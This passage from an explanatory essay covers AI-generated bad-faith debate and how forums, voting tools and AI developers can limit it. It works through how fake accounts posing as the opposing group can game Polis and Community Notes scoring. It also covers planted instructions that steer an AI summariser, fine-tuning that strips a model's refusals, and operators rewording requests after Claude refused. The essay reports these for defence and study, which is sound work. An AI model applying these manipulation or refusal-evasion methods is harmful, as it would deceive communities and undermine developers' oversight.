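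Reddit says it removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day. In July 2026 it reported more than 23 million daily views of spam and said its updated AI systems were preventing about 25,000 spam posts and comments each day, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*. These figures show that the problem is large, but not how many bots get through or how many people the filters wrongly remove. If 1% of the account removals were mistakes, 1,000 people would lose their accounts every day. Most spam is advertising, so the totals are a poor guide to how many debaters are bots.

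### Proof of personhood

A passkey shows that someone approved a login on a particular device. It doesn't show that this person has only one account, since anybody with three phones could approve three. A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to show that an account belongs to a distinct person, without revealing who it is. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by inspecting an identity document or scanning an iris.
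2. The issuer signs a credential, which the person keeps on a phone together with a secret number.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also sends a code, *c* = *H*(secret, forum), where *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

A person always produces the same code on a given forum, so the forum can refuse a second account. Each forum receives a different code, so forums can't find shared members by comparing codes. This would make a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many false identities to gain extra weight, much harder, because an operator with forty personas would need forty people's credentials.

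Some people would probably sell or rent their credentials. If renting one costs $20 and it lasts for 20 comments before the forum bans it, the credential adds $1 to each comment, about 1,800 times the cost of generating the comment with the small model. A ban would also last, because the person behind the credential could not register again. This could make a large automated campaign too expensive, but Graham only needs the credential he already has.

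Ordinary users would lose some anonymity even if nobody learned their names. A nurse may want one account for discussing the bus lane and another for discussing her employer, but a limit of one account per person would make her use the same account for both. A forum could allow each person several accounts, but someone running AI debaters could then also get several accounts for each credential. The issuer might also keep records of who had applied, and people without documents or a suitable phone could be shut out. Communities that rely on pseudonyms have long resisted compulsory identity checks, as PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* notes. Huffman wrote that the best long-term solutions would be private and "ideally not require an ID at all", according to Powered by AI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new 'human verification' requirements*.

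No credential can show who wrote a comment or why. A verified person can still paste in a model's text. If Graham were verified, his polite comments would also carry an official mark of authenticity.

### Detecting the tactics themselves

To detect sealioning directly, software would have to read a whole exchange and track how the questioner responds to each answer. Some of the necessary measures already exist. Dönmez and colleagues automatically scored features including requests for justification, explicit respect and references to other participants. A user whose comments kept scoring high on requests and respect but never addressed anything in the replies would be worth a moderator's attention.

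The hardest part is deciding whether Ines has answered the question. A link to the council's report shows how much time the buses saved, but not what happened to shop takings. The models in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* could debate persuasively but did not show that they understood whether an argument had supporting premises, a skill closely related to judging whether a reply answers a question. Newer models may well be better at it.

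To detect concern trolling, software could compare users' claims about themselves with their other posts. It could flag someone who claims to have "backed this bus lane from the start" but campaigned against it in March. This would miss a persona built for the purpose with a year of consistent posts, and it would also flag people who had honestly changed their minds.

Base rates matter here too. Suppose 1,000 users each ask somebody at least three questions in a row, and 50 of them are sealioning. A detector that is right 90% of the time about both groups would flag 45 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 sincere users. About two-thirds of the people it flagged would be sincere, and many of them would be newcomers with a lot to ask. Punishing all 140 automatically would be a mistake, but a moderator could read their conversations much faster than those of all 1,000.

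## Forum rules and voting designs that limit bad-faith debate

A forum can limit the harm Graham does without finding out what he wants or whether a person is typing his questions. Moderators can judge his conduct over a whole thread, or the forum's designers can remove replies, which he depends on. But strict rules also catch some sincere people, and people can't exchange many reasons without replies.

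### Openness and accusations on r/changemyview

r/changemyview makes openness a condition of starting a discussion. Posters must hold the view they post and show that they are willing to change it. They may not play devil's advocate or use the post as a soapbox, and the moderators expect them to start answering replies within three hours. Since moderators can't see whether someone is open-minded, they look at whether the poster engages with objections or only repeats the original claim. This is a practical version of the test that Claeys took from Sullivan and colleagues, with the poster's own replies as the evidence.

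Commenters don't have to be open to changing their minds. Their direct replies may ask a clarifying question instead of challenging the view, and "Do you have a source for that?" would usually count. If Ines posted her opinion of the bus lane there, she would have to stay and keep an open mind while Graham questioned her all evening. The Zurich researchers' bots were commenters, so the openness rule didn't apply to them.

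The forum also forbids users from accusing anyone of bad faith. Someone who suspects it should ask a clarifying question or report the person to the moderators. This rule discourages the loops of accusation that Assenmacher and colleagues found on Twitter, and protects sincere people whom others have misjudged. But Ines can't warn other readers in the thread about what Graham is doing without breaking the rule.

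The forum's rules, which Willison called "extremely well developed", prohibit users from posting AI-written text without disclosing it, but the Zurich bots broke this rule for four months. A disclosure rule gives moderators a clear reason to remove a bot once they find it, but it doesn't help them find it. People with nothing to hide, such as someone who used a model to translate, are the most likely to comply, and readers may then take their comments less seriously.

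Only 17% of the largest 1% of Reddit's communities had rules on AI content, according to *AI Rules?* (2024). The rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities, which suggests that moderators were then more worried about generated pictures than generated arguments.

### Polite persistence on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have long dealt with people like Graham, because they settle what an article should say by discussing it until they reach a rough consensus, and anyone who outlasts the others has a good chance of getting their way. Wikipedia's talk page guidelines help a little by requiring that discussion be "directed solely toward the improvement of the encyclopedia". An editor on a page about the bus lane could cite this rule to end a series of questions unrelated to the article's text.

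Wikipedia editors are supposed to assume good faith, which means treating others as people who are trying to help unless there is clear evidence that they aren't. A bad-faith debater benefits from this assumption as long as he stays polite. Editors call the resulting problem "civil POV (point of view) pushing", in which someone promotes one side of a subject for months without insulting anybody. The editors who oppose him eventually lose their tempers, and an administrator who looks only for rudeness then punishes them instead of him.

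Wikipedia editors use "bludgeoning" to mean trying to win a discussion by replying to nearly everyone who disagrees, often with the same points. Someone who is sincere, and even right, can still bludgeon a discussion, so nobody has to prove a hidden motive. In this respect Wikipedia's practice is closer to Claeys's view of sealioning than to Johnson's. An editor who persists can be blocked from all editing or banned from a topic. A topic ban would stop Graham from editing about bus lanes but still let him write about butterflies.

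Wikipedia keeps a public record of every comment, so an editor can show that Graham ignored nine answers in a row. But the people he has already tired out have to spend another evening reading the threads and compiling the evidence. This also works only if he uses one account. A few trusted editors can compare accounts' technical records to look for a shared operator, but only after someone becomes suspicious.

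A word limit for each person requires less investigation. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the worst disputes, has sometimes limited editors to 1,000 words each in formal discussions about the Arab–Israeli conflict. This works well against someone who posts essays, but it would hardly affect a sea lion. A sea lion could ask "Do you have a source for that?" 142 times within that limit, and Ines would need almost 24 hours to reply if each answer took ten minutes.

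A forum that wanted to stop sealioning would do better to limit questions than words. For example, it could require a user who has asked someone two questions in a thread to respond to the answers before asking a third. Moderators would still have to decide whether Graham's "Thanks, but is there an independent source?" counted as a response. Forty personas could also ask Ines eighty questions between them unless the forum limited how many she could receive. That limit would save her time, but the bots might use it up before a neighbour could ask a real question.

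### Wikipedia's rules on model-written comments

English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles in March 2026, with exceptions for basic copyediting and translation. It is a little looser about comments, which are covered by an information page on large language models that describes the site's practices but is not a formal policy. The page tells editors not to have a model compose their comments, on the grounds that a comment is no use in a discussion unless it represents an actual person's thoughts. Other editors may strike out or collapse obviously machine-written comments, and someone who keeps posting them may be blocked.

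Editors may still use a model to refine how they express their own ideas. The neighbour who writes in Polish could use one to check her grammar, although the page recommends a translation tool instead, since a chatbot may change what she meant. This rule is better than one that only separates human from AI writing, because it depends on whose thoughts the comment contains. It is also harder to enforce, because readers cannot see what she typed before the model changed it.

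Because of the word "obviously", the rule mostly catches careless users. Since September 2026 the site's visual editor has warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata, but anyone can remove the metadata or retype the words. Wikipedia accepts these gaps partly to protect honest editors. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), some people naturally write like a model, and sanctions need more evidence than style. The passage suggests looking at the person's recent edits and whether the text meets the site's content policies.

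Under the information page, when editors are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote part of an article, whoever added the text must also show that it is sound. Other editors don't have to list its faults, and demanding that they do so "could be a wasted effort". This makes sealioning harder, since a person who pasted in a page of machine-written text can't then make volunteers justify every deletion. However, it also means that editors will sometimes delete accurate text.

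### Voting without replies on Polis

Polis, an open-source program for public consultations, doesn't let participants reply to each other. The convener starts with a few short statements, such as "The bus lane should become permanent." Participants see one statement at a time and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters. Graham can vote against Ines's statement or add one about shop takings, but he can't ask her for a third source.

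Governments and campaigns have used Polis in several countries, including for a Taiwanese consultation on how to regulate Uber. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis consultations. Half had 332 participants or fewer, and the largest had more than 33,000.

Removing replies does less to prevent insinuation. A statement such as "The council should reveal who profits from the bus lane" fits easily into 140 characters, and nobody can post a correction underneath. Readers may become suspicious even if they press "pass", as the students in Swann and colleagues' study did after hearing only the questions. The convener can reject such a statement, but has to judge whether its author meant to accuse someone.

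Polis also uses the votes to look for common ground. It sorts participants into opinion groups, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines as sets of people who tend to agree with each other. It then gives each statement a score that is high only if every group tends to agree with it. This is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours contributions approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

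For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees:

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2).

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and keep it close to one half when there are few votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is the product of these estimates across all groups.

Suppose that 60 of the 80 voters in group A agree that the bus lane should become permanent, but only 10 of the 60 in group B do. The score is

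61/82 × 11/62 = 0.13.

Now suppose an operator adds 100 fake votes in favour. In an ordinary poll, support would rise from 50% to 71%. On Polis, the effect depends on which group the fake voters are in.

| Votes | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Polis score | Lower of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes only | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| With 100 fake votes in A | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
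| With 100 fake votes in B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Adding supporters to the group that already supports the lane barely raises the score, but having them pose as opponents of the lane nearly quadruples it. The system is therefore weakest against people who pretend to be on the other side, as concern trolls already do.

To get into group B, the fake accounts have to vote like group B on other statements, which takes little effort. Polis normally places people in groups once they have cast seven votes, according to Gelauff, so 100 accounts would need about 700 votes. The operator can see how to vote because Polis shows everyone which statements are typical of each group, to help them understand people they disagree with. Unless the convener requires a login, Polis recognises participants mainly by a browser cookie, so a script can appear as a new participant each time it clears its cookies.

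The example keeps the groups fixed, but adding 100 fake voters to 140 real ones would probably change them. If the fake voters voted alike and resembled neither side, Polis might make them a third group. Their unanimous support would then multiply the score by 101/102, leaving it at 0.13. An operator who didn't make the fake accounts vote like one of the existing groups could therefore add 100 votes without raising the score.

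### Spoiling agreement is easier

An operator who wants to prevent agreement doesn't need to disguise fake voters as members of an existing group. A statement supported by 56 of the 80 voters in group A and 42 of the 60 in group B would score 0.48. A hundred fake votes against it would cut the score to 0.18 if the fake voters were in group B, to 0.22 if they were in group A, and to below 0.01 if they formed a group of their own.

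The score lets a small group united against a statement keep it from ranking highly, so that a majority can't simply outvote everyone else. Honest minorities need that protection, but the software can't distinguish them from a hundred accounts that vote against everything. It is therefore easier for a bad-faith participant to keep a town from finding common ground than to fake an agreement.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) argues that the score is flawed even when every voter is honest. Suppose group A has 70 members, group B has 30, and 60 people in total agree with a statement. If 60% of each group agrees, the product of the two approval rates is 0.36. If everyone in B agrees but only 43% of A does, the product is 0.43, even though most people would call the first statement the better bridge. Remesh, another consultation platform, uses the lowest approval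 rate among the groups instead. Extra votes in A then have no effect, but impostors in B gain even more than they do with the product, as the last column of the table shows.

Their main objection is that both platforms rely on a single way of dividing people. They propose dividing participants once for every other statement, by whether they approve of it, and averaging the results. Impostors could then no longer succeed by copying one group, but they could vote at random on everything except the statement they wanted to promote. This would put impostors on both sides of every division and raise its approval on both.

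The groups are also less reliable than they appear in a published report. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 consultations, and in 42 of them the result differed from the number Polis had reported. This happens because Polis updates its groups from their previous state as votes come in, instead of recalculating them from scratch at the end. Gelauff recommends that conveners clean the data and do their own analysis afterwards, which would also let them look for large numbers of accounts with suspiciously similar votes.

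### Flooding and burying statements

Voting doesn't require a language model, so on Polis an operator loses most of the advantage of being able to generate text easily. But the operator can still use a model to submit statements. Polis gives new statements priority so that somebody will vote on them. Gelauff calculates that a statement with no votes is about ten times as likely to come up next as one with twenty evenly divided votes. An operator who submitted thousands of generated statements could therefore fill much of what real participants see. In consultations that stay open to new statements, the median participant already gets through only 15% of those available.

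Ten accounts could also keep most people from seeing Ines's statement by voting against it early. When the system chooses which statements to show, one whose first ten votes are all in favour gets 121 times the weight of one whose first ten are all against, other things being equal. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

Conveners can prevent flooding by approving each statement before it appears, as they did in about half of the consultations with a known policy. Across these and the more open consultations, conveners rejected 45% of about 37,000 submitted statements. Polis doesn't tell people whether a convener has rejected their statement, so someone who describes a problem with a bus lane might never learn that other participants never saw it.

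Polis also prevents honest participants from having most of the conversation. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes the general tradeoff, in which such systems handle large numbers of people by restricting what each can do. Ines can't explain why four minutes matter to someone catching a connecting train, and a shopkeeper with a sincere question about deliveries can't ask it. The median first visit in Gelauff's data lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants demonstrably came back. Polis protects people from sealioning partly by leaving out the exchange of reasons that makes a discussion a deliberation, so it is better suited to finding out where a town agrees than to helping residents think a question through.

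### Community Notes

Community Notes, on X, applies bridging to corrections instead of opinions. Volunteers write notes to add context to misleading posts, and others rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. To decide this, its software finds the numbers that best fit all past ratings, using the formula

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

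Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the rater tends to rate, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which the software infers from earlier ratings, and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain. A note generally needs an *i*ₙ of about 0.40 to appear.

Imagine two camps of 50 raters with viewpoints of +1 and −1, a μ of 0.3, and no differences in generosity. Everyone in the first camp gives a note 1 (helpful), and everyone in the second gives it 0. The ratings fit an *i*ₙ of 0.2 and an *f*ₙ of 0.5, so the note stays hidden. A hundred more raters from the first camp would change nothing, because the formula already predicts that they will like it. But if a hundred impostors had built up a record of rating like the second camp, that camp's average would rise to 0.67, *i*ₙ would rise to 0.53, and X would show the note. (The real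 formula also pulls its estimates towards zero, so a note needs a good number of ratings.)

As on Polis, blocking something is easier than promoting it. If both camps gave a note an average of 0.9, its *i*ₙ would be 0.6. A hundred fake raters in either camp who all gave it 0 would lower this to 0.3 and hide the note. In 2025, Truong and colleagues simulated attacks on Community Notes and found that bad raters making up only 5% to 20% of all raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice. X makes such attacks harder by requiring contributors to have an established account and a verified phone number, but a patient operator can buy or prepare accounts.

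In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs write notes but left the rating to people. This division is sensible because a model can draft a correction in seconds, and people from both camps still have to approve it. But the raters are busy, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could hardly tell a model's false claims from its accurate ones. A program that learned from past ratings might get better at writing notes that both camps like without getting better at checking facts.

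The drawback for honest users is that accurate notes often stay hidden. On a divisive subject, the side a note embarrasses may never rate it helpful, and a false post can spread widely while the raters decide. A town forum could use bridging more modestly, by pinning Ines's links to the top of the thread if both supporters and opponents of the bus lane marked them as helpful. Newcomers would then see the links before they saw Graham asking for them again.

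### How many fake voters a vote can survive

Bridging makes some fake votes useless, but any voting rule can withstand only a limited number of them. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) study this limit in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*. They call a rule safe if fake voters can't change the status quo against the wishes of honest voters, and live if honest voters can still change it when fake voters oppose them. The simplest way to make a vote safer is to add imaginary votes for the status quo, and the researchers prove that no other method offers a better trade-off between safety and liveness.

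Suppose the forum votes on a change to the bus lane, and 30 of the 100 votes are fake. If the 70 residents split evenly, the fake votes can pass the change 65 to 35. Adding 30 votes for the status quo makes this a tie, so the change fails. If all 70 residents want the change and the fake votes oppose it, the residents still win 70 to 60, even with the 30 added votes against them.

With 34 fakes and 66 residents, the forum would have to add 34 votes to be safe. The residents would then lose by 66 to 68 even if they all agreed. In general, if *s* is the share of votes that are fake, the forum must add *s* votes for the status quo, and a unanimous public can win only if

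1 − *s* > 2*s*.

The rule can therefore be both safe and live only while fewer than a third of the votes are fake.

Low turnout makes the limit much tighter. If 20 of the 70 residents in the first example don't vote, the other 50 can't beat the 60 votes against them. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which about 4,800 of roughly 64,000 eligible people (7.5%) took part. Adding 2,400 fake voters would have made a third of the total fake. The trade-off improves if nonvoters are a random sample, but on a local controversy they probably aren't.

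Adding votes for the status quo also helps bad-faith debaters who only want to stop the council from acting. Claeys compared endless debate to a filibuster, which has the same aim. Since the bus lane is a trial, somebody must also decide whether "no change" means keeping it or letting it end.

Identity checks reduce the number of fake voters, but verified people can still coordinate. In *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) simulated a vote in which nobody had a second account. Before voting, each simulated voter saw a short list of recommended arguments, ranked by the support they had received and by the links that other voters had made between them. A coordinated flood made the range of arguments on the lists collapse. The lists kept much more of their range when each link was weighted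 by how many different people had made it. A forum could likewise count how many people asked about shop takings instead of how many times someone asked.

### AI facilitators

A forum could also use a language model as a facilitator, which takes part in a discussion to improve it, for instance by summarising points or asking someone to clarify. In the bus lane thread, it might write, "Ines has linked to the council's report and a university evaluation. Graham, which of their findings do you dispute?" This would show newcomers that Ines had answered, and it would shift some of the work to Graham.

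Some evidence suggests that AI can improve discussions. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, people discussed gun control in pairs, and a model privately suggested more considerate ways to phrase some messages. People whose partners received these suggestions rated the conversation more highly, but their opinions of gun control didn't change. Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that people preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. But the volunteers in both experiments had agreed to a structured discussion, so the results are better evidence that AI can help people who want to get along than that it can handle Graham, whose messages are already considerate.

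A facilitator also has to know when to stay silent. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) had models facilitate discussions between simulated users, including trolls. The models kept intervening when there was no need. Human participants might have reacted differently from the simulated ones, but the result is worrying because unnecessary interventions can make a discussion more toxic, as Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*. An assistant that commented on every exchange would also give Ines more to read.

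Korre and colleagues report better results when a facilitator talks to an offender before disciplining them, which seems a fair way to treat someone who may be sincere. They also find that models can reliably label politeness and disagreement in individual comments but are worse at judging a whole discussion, which they would need to do to notice sealioning. A facilitator that judged each comment separately might well ask Ines to be more civil.

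### Summaries and planted instructions

Summaries could help even more than facilitators, because much of the harm Graham does depends on newcomers not reading earlier comments. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, has suggested using AI to bring editors up to date on long discussions. A summary that listed each question once, with its answer, would make repeating the question largely pointless. It would also save officials some reading when a consultation draws thousands of comments.

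A model that summarises a thread reads everything in it, including text meant to influence the model. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied such attacks with data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment. Participants who plant instructions in their contributions can try to amplify one opinion, suppress another or redirect the group's supposed consensus. How well this works depends on how opinions are divided and on the attacker's rhetorical strategy.

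This attack takes less effort than the ones on voting, because one comment may be enough, while those require a third of the votes or a hundred impostors. Other participants might not notice it, since the summary would be fluent and few of them would compare it with the thread.

Gudiño-Rosero tested a defence that screens contributions for planted instructions, converts opinions into a structured form before the model combines them, and further trains the model to resist such instructions. Each step can also affect honest people. A screening program may reject a harmless comment, and a structured form may keep someone's position on the bus lane but lose the reason for it. A forum can reduce the risk by linking every line of the summary to the comments behind it and letting participants object before anyone relies on the summary. Ines would then have to check how the model summarised her argument,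 but that should take her less time than finding Graham another source.

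## What AI developers can refuse, monitor and require

AI developers can train their models to refuse to write bad-faith comments, but a model first has to recognise one. "Write a polite question asking Ines for evidence" is a harmless request, and most people who make it probably want the evidence. The harm comes from asking her twenty times, ignoring her answers or posting under a false identity, which all happen after the model has written the question.

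### Four kinds of request

Some requests reveal more about the user's aim than others.

| Request | Example | What the conversation reveals | Who might ask honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate practice | "Play a sceptical neighbour and keep asking me for sources" | Almost nothing | A student or a nervous speaker |
| One-sided essay | "Make the strongest case against the bus lane" | A one-sided aim, but no deception | Most campaigners |
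| False personal testimony | "Write as a bus driver who nearly hit a cyclist in the lane" | A persona, but not whether it is false | A novelist, or that driver |
| Fleet of personas | "Write forty replies to Ines from forty different residents" | Usually the deception itself | A researcher, or someone training moderators |

Debate practice and sealioning, which means repeatedly asking for evidence in bad faith, can look identical to a model. In both cases, it receives an instruction to keep asking for sources, followed by someone's attempts to supply them. A student who is practising types her own answers, while a sealioning operator's script pastes in answers from the person being targeted.

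The forty residents are the easiest case only if the operator asks for them all at once. A script would normally give each account its own conversation, so a model writing as one resident would have no evidence that the other 39 existed.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 offers a way to decide such cases, which is to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. If a thousand people asked for one polite question about evidence, refusing would frustrate nearly all of them and do little to help Ines, since a sea lion can easily write that question himself. Far fewer people would have a good reason to ask for forty invented residents to post in a real thread.

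### The developers' rules

OpenAI has one set of rules for its models and another for its customers. Its *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models and gives each rule a level of authority. Users can override defaults but not hard rules. For example, OpenAI explained in March 2026 that users can override the default against abusing people by asking to be roasted.

One hard rule forbids models from writing anything designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. A model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It should not tailor political persuasion to a user who asks the model to change his mind, because anyone could pose as the target to get tailored text. Under this rule, a model should refuse to exploit Ines's fear of looking unreasonable, but it can ask her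 for a source.

The Model Spec leaves most bad-faith debate to OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI writes that violations such as spam are hard to prevent through a model's behaviour because they concern "how content is used after it is generated". When a user's purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume good intentions, and it should not ask about the purpose just to decide whether to refuse. For example, if a user keeps requesting polite questions to post in an online debate, ChatGPT isn't supposed to ask why they need them before deciding whether to help.

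OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid customers to use its services for deceit, spam, impersonation, political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions ban public campaign chatbots and astroturfing, including fake testimonials and comments, but customers can still get help with a speech that a person will deliver. The bus lane is not on a ballot, so a flood of questions about it would probably not count as campaigning. Attributing those questions to forty invented residents would break the rules on deceit.

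Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits text to Claude, including businesses that build products on it and their users. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the policy, reproduces a clause against using Claude to convince people that they are communicating with a human when they aren't. This clause suits AI debaters better than election rules do, because it applies to any subject. An operator who ran even one AI debater while hiding that it was automated would break it.

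The constitution also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when it is playing a persona. If Ines asked an automated Graham whether he was a bot, Claude would have to recognise that a real person wanted to know, and the operator's script could still discard an honest answer before posting it. The constitution's honesty rules cover only Claude's sincere assertions, so they do not forbid writing a persuasive essay at a user's request. Claude has to decide whether to write one by weighing the harm the essay might do.

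In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for. The threshold covers models that could substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model that ruined many town forums by repeatedly asking for sources would probably fall well below that threshold.

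By contrast, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The revised framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It planned to rely instead on the Model Spec, the ban on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

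Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI fakes, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the problem, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. The researcher seems right about sealioning, since a test before release might show that a model can ask for sources politely, but not how many customers will use it to wear people out.

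### What models refuse in tests

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured whether models would try to persuade people, not whether they succeeded. For their Attempt to Persuade evaluation, they told twelve models to argue for statements drawn from a set of 600, which ranged from harmless opinions to calls for mass murder. GPT-4o played a user who disagreed, and judged whether each reply was an attempt at persuasion. Its judgements matched the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time.

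Every model argued for the harmless statements, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused any of the controversial ones. On plainly harmful subjects, the models refused to help with a crime far more often than they refused to persuade someone else to commit one. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with acts such as mass murder, but when told to persuade another person to commit such acts, it tried in 59 of 100 cases.

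Safeguards were also easy to remove. The researchers trained GPT-4o further through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, using a method that gets past the service's checks. The model's refusal rate fell from between 9% and 39%, depending on the kind of harm, to 2% or less.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test on newer models.

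| Model | Attempts to persuade on plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | About 25% |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the results show that refusal depends on what a developer trains for and does not improve automatically with each release. In its own tests, Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more than earlier models did. Google saw no evidence that the model succeeded more often, but Kowal and colleagues point out that there was too little data to rule this out.

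These tests are a poor guide to sealioning because they vary what a model argues for, but not how it argues. The bus lane would be among the harmless or controversial subjects, and nearly every model complied with requests about those. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control over AI.

In a 2025 study, models tried to persuade users less often over the course of ten turns, as conversations drifted off the subject or the models began to flatter the user. An automated Graham might stray from his purpose in the same way, although a script could repeat his instructions before each reply.

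Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the company sent its models 600 requests about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). In simulated influence operations, where the user worked towards a deceptive goal over several messages, the models responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time, respectively. Harmful requests therefore seem harder to recognise when they are spread over several messages.

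Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run such an operation without further prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when their trained safeguards were in place. Without those safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction in practice.

Companies that grade their own models have an interest in good results, so outside audits are useful. *SpecEval* (2025) reports how well 16 models followed published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Even in this outside audit, the main scores came from a model made by the same company as the model being tested.

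Refusals can differ between products too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. Six chatbots declined to endorse false claims about elections in text, even under pressure, but every tool the team tried produced deceptive images, video or audio. When the team asked for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, the program Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Google's Gemini then put the ballots back. An operator could split a deceptive comment between models in the same way, having one write a polite question and another add a bus driver's life story.

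Refusals also make persuasion studies harder to compare. Suppose a model shifts opinions by 10 points when it complies but refuses 40% of requests. Its average effect is 6 points if researchers count refusals as zero and 10 if they leave them out. Five of the seven academic studies that *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) draws on do not mention refusals. A low score in such a study could mean that the model was unconvincing or that it often refused.

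### Watching accounts as well as conversations

An operator who meets a refusal can reword the request. If a model refuses a share *r* of attempts at random, the average number of attempts for each success is

1 / (1 − *r*).

If a model refused 90% of requests, an operator would need ten attempts per comment on average. With a small model, this would raise the cost of each comment from about a twentieth of a cent to about half a cent, so refusals alone barely affect an operator's budget.

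They matter more if the developer keeps count. A hundred comments would involve about 900 refusals. If each refusal had only a 1% chance of leading to a ban, the chance of the account surviving them all would be

0.99⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 8,500. In practice an operator would learn which wording works, and the refusals would become rarer. The Turkish company behind the fake accounts in Malaysia did this. According to Anthropic, when Claude declined a request, the operator negotiated blander wording and carried on building the same thing. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. That refusal did not end the campaign, but it may have spared the people it would have named.

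In account-level monitoring, developers look for patterns across everything a customer does. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text, flag possible violations. Investigators then examine the account and search for others like it. They can ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the classifiers.

Requests that seem innocent in one conversation can look suspicious when a developer compares hundreds. In the operations Anthropic found, the same instruction files appeared almost word for word in many sessions. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, but his software always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Short comments on American tariffs are unremarkable on their own, but OpenAI found that accounts generating them were also editing work reports and designing systems to monitor social media, which suggests that the comments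 were written as part of a job.

An automated Graham would leave this kind of evidence in his operator's account, as a long series of exchanges in which other people supplied sources and the model generated requests for more. A forum moderator needs the same evidence of conduct over time, and a developer could have it for every forum the operator used. But a company that sells debate practice to schools would produce similar records, and the developer can't be sure which replies are shown to people who never agreed to take part.

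Developers and forums could therefore help each other. Anthropic first learned of the Central African operation from an outside group that investigates Russian influence. A moderator who suspected Graham could send his comments to the main developers, who could search their records for the same text. The search would fail if he had rewritten the text before posting it or used another company's model.

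Monitoring also means software scans everyone's conversations, including the drafts of honest campaigners who have good reason to distrust a large company or their own government. OpenAI says it has privacy safeguards and review processes, but its customers have to trust it on this. Refusal is less intrusive because it requires only the current conversation.

### Operators who run their own models

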